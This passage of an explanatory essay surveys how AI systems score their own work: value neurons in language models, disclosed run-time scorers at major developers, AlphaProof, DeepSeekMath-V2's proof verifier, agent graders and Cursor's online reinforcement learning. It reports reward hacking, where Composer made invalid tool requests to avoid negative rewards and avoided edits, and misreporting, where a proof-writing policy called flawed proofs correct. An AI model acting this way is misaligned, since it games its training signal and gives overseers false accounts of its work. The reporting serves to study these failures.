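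To find an objective, an experimenter would have to identify an internal quantity that is higher for one final arrangement of boxes than for another, then raise it for an arrangement the agent normally avoids. If the network then planned new routes to that arrangement, on levels with quite different walls, the quantity would be working as an objective. The equivalent test in chess would be to raise the network's internal rating of a losing position and see whether it started playing toward that position.

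### Value-like signals in language models

In language models, researchers have found something closer to a score. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) point out in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that earlier studies decoded a model's confidence, or the correctness of its answers, from all the activations in a layer at once. Xu and colleagues looked for the particular neurons responsible (a neuron is one number in a layer's output).

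Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important. The probe kept its accuracy with less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which they call value neurons. They found value neurons in several models, and for coding and instruction-following as well as maths. By the end of a response, the probe's score for ranking correct answers above wrong ones was mostly above 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

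The probe also made a prediction before the model had written anything. The only input at that point was the question, so the neurons could simply have been encoding how difficult it looked.

Xu and colleagues then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, in one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning. They did the same with equally small groups of neurons chosen in other ways. These are the average accuracies on MATH-500 over four layers:

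| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a method for ranking importance | 65.8% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |

In a second test, removing the value neurons from one of these layers cut accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward.

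Answer length may be a simpler explanation for the difference between the factual and maths results. A factual answer takes a few tokens, while a maths solution may take hundreds. If the damage added a fatal error at 0.2% of tokens, it would spoil about 1% of five-token answers and 63% of 500-token solutions, whatever the neurons represented. The factual test also used the layer where the damage was mildest. Damaging that layer reduced accuracy on MATH-500 to 37.0%, but damaging another reduced it to 1.2%. It would be useful to repeat the factual test with that other layer damaged.

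Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary and say that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Removing such activations can badly disrupt a network, even if they have nothing to do with value. The researchers also don't yet know how much the choice of neurons depends on the samples used to train the probe.

They also report a second group, dopamine neurons, which track changes in the chance of success. To measure those changes, they had the model finish its solution many times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it succeeded. If the success rate rises from 40% to 80% over a paragraph, the change is +0.4 (with no discounting), much like the error δ in an actor-critic update. In their examples, these neurons' activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. Zeroing the value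 neurons in earlier layers made the dopamine neurons much worse at predicting these changes, which suggests the two groups are connected.

The value neurons may have existed before reinforcement learning, in which case they are not a critic that this training left in the weights. Xu and colleagues compared two models trained from the same Qwen base model in different reinforcement-learning runs, and the value neurons overlapped far more than chance would predict. One possible reason is that both models inherited them from the base model. A model trained to predict text that includes a lot of worked mathematics could learn from that alone to distinguish promising solutions from hopeless ones.

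Setting neurons to zero is a delete test, and it can't show whether the model uses these signals to choose its next step. An alter test would raise the value neurons' activity after a wrong step and lower it after a right one, with the problem and the text unchanged. If the model then kept building on the wrong step and abandoned the right one, the neurons would be guiding its choices. If it reasoned as before, they would look more like a forecast of success that the model doesn't act on, and if it produced nonsense, more like parts it needs for some other purpose.

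## What developers disclose about deployed systems

Outsiders can't switch off neurons or swap critics inside a commercial chatbot, so they depend mostly on the developer's launch posts, safety reports and documentation to learn whether it uses a scorer at run time.

### Anthropic's scoring model

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), published with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes two ways to use more computing on a question. The model can write one longer chain of reasoning, or it can write many separate chains, with a vote or a scoring model choosing among them. Anthropic tested the second method on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% with a learned scoring model and the equivalent of 256 samples per question. Extra samples kept improving results past the point where majority voting stopped benefiting from them.

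The post adds that this kind of parallel sampling "isn't available in our newly-deployed model", so users in February 2025 got the policy without the scoring model used to reach the 84.8%. Developers seldom state so plainly that a product lacks a component, but the statement covers only that model at that date.

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it again reported coding results for which an internal scoring model had picked the best attempt. A commenter in meetpateltech's *Claude 4* thread on Hacker News complained that the company didn't disclose the number of attempts or the basis for choosing among them.

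Anthropic gave more detail about the procedure later that year, in its notes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It reports a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults in which a repair counts only if all the project's tests pass. The score is an average over ten trials with "no test-time compute", which evidently means no parallel attempts, because the model could still use up to 200,000 tokens for thinking.

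R&D World explains how Anthropic reached its higher figure of 82%. The company sampled several repairs in parallel, discarded any that broke the visible regression tests (which check that existing features still work), and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. The system therefore used a program as a verifier, then a learned scorer. Together they added 4.8 points, or about 24 of the 500 problems, but the two figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

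Even the 77.2% runs may have included a kind of scorer, because Anthropic prompted the model to write its own tests before attempting a repair. Such tests rate drafts at run time, although the policy itself wrote them.

Neither figure describes an ordinary user's session, which may have a different prompt and different tools. *Claude Sonnet 5*, a list of scores from the coding-tool vendor Verdent, gives Sonnet 4.5 a score of 69.8% when run by the independent testing firm vals.ai with its own standard setup. That is 7.4 points below Anthropic's single-attempt figure, a bigger gap than that between single attempts and selection. Vals.ai couldn't have repeated the 82% result without Anthropic's scoring model.

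### Parallel modes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI sells a mode that uses parallel computing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, August 2025) states that ChatGPT offers gpt-5-thinking in "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute", under the name gpt-5-thinking-pro. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro in nearly the same words, as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a parallel setting.

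Those descriptions establish that the ordinary and Pro versions share their weights. They omit the number of attempts, whether the system picks one answer, takes a vote or merges several, and what judges the attempts. OpenAI's wording is consistent with Lambert's remark that "Pro" tiers often use methods related to best-of-n, and also with a system in which the model reads all its own drafts and writes a new answer.

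With GPT-5, OpenAI treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro version's and didn't rerun the tests in Pro's parallel setting. It still generally does this for GPT-5.5, but it evaluates Pro separately in certain cases because the setting could materially change the risks. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, twenty independent attempts would include at least one success 64% of the time. A good enough scorer would find that success, but a poor one might leave the rate near 5%. The size of the added risk therefore depends on the scorer, which OpenAI doesn't describe.

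Google's equivalent is Deep Think, which it released to subscribers in August 2025. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* says that Gemini generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them "before arriving at the best answer", but doesn't say what determines which answer is best. When Google previewed the mode in May 2025, *‘Deep Think’ boosts the performance of Google’s flagship Google Gemini AI model* (Wiggers, 2025) called the company "vague on the inner workings".

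TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) later quoted Jack Rae of Google DeepMind describing parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other". If the chains integrate, Deep Think is more than best-of-n, which returns one of its drafts unchanged. 9to5Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think rolling out now for Google AI Ultra* also quoted Google as saying that new reinforcement-learning techniques encourage the model to use the extended reasoning. Training may therefore have taught the policy to compare its own ideas, which would leave no separate scorer to delete, but Google's statements are also compatible with a separate scorer.

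The product also differs from the related Google model that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. That model takes hours to work through hard problems. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about these releases, quotes Google's statement that the released version is faster and reaches bronze level on the same problems, by Google's own evaluation.

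### AlphaProof and its proof checker

Google DeepMind has disclosed far more about AlphaProof, a research system that proves theorems in Lean. Lean is a formal language for mathematics whose software checks every logical step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with a policy and a value function, like AlphaZero's. The policy suggests tactics, which are commands that advance a proof by one step. The value function estimates how many more tactics the proof needs.

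In training, each tactic receives a reward of −1, so the shortest proof has the highest return. If a proof splits into parts that all need proving, the return depends only on the longest part. A split into parts of 3 and 7 tactics has a return of −7, while a split into 5 and 5 has a return of −5. The rule therefore favours dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof keeps its value function and searches with it at run time. The search converts each estimate V, which is minus the number of steps left, into a score:

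Q = γ^(−V − 1)

If γ were 0.9, a branch with one step left would score 1, one with three left would score 0.81, and one with ten left would score 0.39. Lean runs each proposed tactic and rejects the invalid ones. When the search finds a complete proof, a separate run of Lean checks it again and confirms that it relies only on Lean's standard axioms.

Errors in the two run-time scorers have different consequences. If the value function is wrong, AlphaProof wastes time on a hopeless branch or neglects a good one, but Lean still won't accept an invalid proof. KataGo had no exact check on its value estimates mid-game, so it acted on the wrong ones and lost.

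Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. Hubert and colleagues used a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into about 80 million formal ones for training. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, the model's first translation was correct 60% of the time. A mistranslation does little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it. In a contest, AlphaProof would be solving the wrong problem, so experts wrote the formal statements for the 2024 IMO by hand.

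### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its learned verifier

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained a language model to check these proofs. Experts first graded a sample, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors and 0 to fatally flawed ones. This verifier model learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.

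A verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but inventing the faults. The researchers therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported faults were real, and added its verdict to the reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by that same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before.

The verifier's grade then served as the reward for training a policy to write proofs, using GRPO. When the researchers asked the policy to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they had it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

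reward = 0.76 × proof's grade + 0.24 × accuracy of self-grade × quality of self-assessment

A policy gets 0 for claiming a perfect grade on a fatally flawed proof and 0.24 for describing the flaws accurately. On a proof worth 0.5, an honest assessment brings the total to 0.62, while claiming a perfect grade brings it to at most 0.50.

Shao and colleagues say this makes the model "explicitly aware of its reward function" and able to maximize the reward by deliberate reasoning. Turner doubted that training would usually make reward an agent's aim, but here the developers set out to teach the model to predict its training reward and revise its work until the prediction is high. Nobody has reported whether the model would prefer a high grade for an invalid proof to a low grade for a valid one, so Turner's test would still need an experiment.

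In the most intensive setting, one model both writes and checks the proofs. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and writes 64 analyses of each. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average grade, pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that found faults, and has the model write a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

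With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs, which is much better evidence than the verifier's own grades. If the 64 checks were independent and each missed a certain flaw 90% of the time, all of them would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But one model makes all the checks, so they may share a blind spot, as KataGo's evaluations did.

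The paper also reports that, in a test on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing a proof in one attempt, according to DeepSeek's final verifier. Training had optimized the model against earlier versions of that verifier, so overoptimization could account for some of the lead.

### Agents with a separate grader

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced outcomes, a feature for work that no proof checker can verify, such as a spreadsheet or a legal draft. The customer writes a rubric listing the criteria for success, and a separate grader compares the agent's work with it. If the work falls short, the grader names the unmet criteria and the agent tries again.

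*Define outcomes*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, sets a default of three rounds and a maximum of 20. It advises customers to write criteria that the grader can check, such as a price column containing numbers, because vague criteria produce erratic grades. Anthropic says the grader works in a separate context window, so it has no access to the agent's reasoning and is less likely to accept a shortcut. The documentation doesn't specify which model does the grading or how Anthropic trained it.

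This design puts an objective in the input and consults it through a scorer. A customer can change the rubric between tasks without retraining anything. Changing the rubric would be only a rough alter test, however, because the customer submits it with the task and the agent may simply follow it as an instruction. A cleaner test would give the agent and the grader different rubrics and check whether successive drafts moved towards the grader's.

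The grader gives the agent feedback but doesn't block bad work. If the rounds run out, grading stops and the session goes idle, but the customer can still download the agent's files or continue the session as a conversation. Spiral, a writing product from the media company Every, adds a stricter rule and returns only drafts that pass.

In Anthropic's own tests, adding a grader raised the success rate by up to 10 points over ordinary prompting, with the largest gains on difficult problems. Anthropic doesn't say whether ordinary prompting allowed as many rounds of revision, so some of the gain may come from extra revision rather than the grader's judgement.

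### Training that continues in use

Both tests for locating an objective hold the policy's weights fixed, as most products do between releases, but AlphaProof's weights can change while it works on a single problem. When ordinary search fails, a Gemini model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original problem, using the same reward and Lean checks as in its main training. It stops working on a problem once it finds a proof.

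Hubert and colleagues report these success rates on past non-geometry IMO problems and on Putnam problems held back from training. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU day is one chip running for a day.

| Method | Average computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
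| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems this way, each after two to three days of training. Another DeepMind system solved a geometry problem, and the four solutions earned 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

In this mode, the system is still using the reward function to update its policy while a user waits for the answer. Changing the reward at the start could therefore affect that answer, whereas changing it after a PPO policy has finished training would not affect the policy's answers. Testing the system properly would mean testing the whole procedure, including its weight updates.

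The code editor Cursor trains on what its users do. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, and the user presses the Tab key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

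0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other parts of the code, and Cursor hasn't published the full formula.

GitHub's Copilot addressed the same problem with a score computed at run time. Jain cites the programmer Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that the score was based on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score predicted whether the user would accept a suggestion.

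An engineer could make Copilot show suggestions more often by lowering its 15% threshold, and the change would take effect immediately. Lowering Cursor's threshold from 25% to 15% would require training the model further with new rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. Jain assumes that the Tab model has learned some internal estimate of the acceptance probability p but reports no test of this. He also says that Cursor shows a prediction only if the model has "sufficient confidence", so Cursor may apply a run-time threshold as well.

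Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people used the editor equally often, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

By March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues were applying a similar method to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, as they describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They convert users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. They run each version through a set of tests before release, so test scores also help decide which weights users get. In a trial with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

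Jackson and colleagues describe only parts of the reward, mainly to explain how it went wrong. At first they discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. The team calls this behavior deliberate, but a simpler process could produce it. If attempts at a hard task mostly earn negative rewards, each update makes attempting it less likely. The probabilities of Composer's possible responses add up to 1, so invalid requests become more likely even though no update rewarded them. Counting invalid requests as failures fixed the problem.

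Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize code it hadn't written. The team noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

### The systems side by side

In this table, "none described" means that the developer's account mentions no scorer. The operator may still use one.

| System | Training objective | Run-time scorer | Source |
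|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high-compute benchmark runs | Not given in the benchmark notes | Regression tests, then an internal scoring model | Anthropic; R&D World |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Same model as GPT-5.5 | Parallel computing, with no selection method disclosed | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Includes reinforcement learning that encourages extended reasoning | Combines and revises ideas, with no scorer disclosed | Google; 9to5Google |
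| AlphaProof | Shortest proof that Lean accepts | Learned value function and Lean | Hubert and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Learned verifier's grade, plus honest self-assessment | The same model, acting as verifier | Shao and colleagues |
| Claude Managed Agents with outcomes | Not given | Separate grader with the customer's rubric | Anthropic |
| Cursor Tab | Users' acceptances and rejections | None described, apart from a confidence condition | Jain |
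| GitHub Copilot in 2022 | Not given | Filter that probably predicted acceptance | Jain |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses, only partly specified | None described | Jackson and colleagues |

Outsiders have checked few of these claims. Copilot's filter, which Thakkar found himself, is an exception. Anyone with Lean can check the proofs that Hubert and colleagues published, but this confirms only the answers, not the account of how AlphaProof reached them. The public has only the companies' own statements about the scoring model behind Claude's benchmark results, the selection step in OpenAI's Pro modes and the rewards at Cursor.
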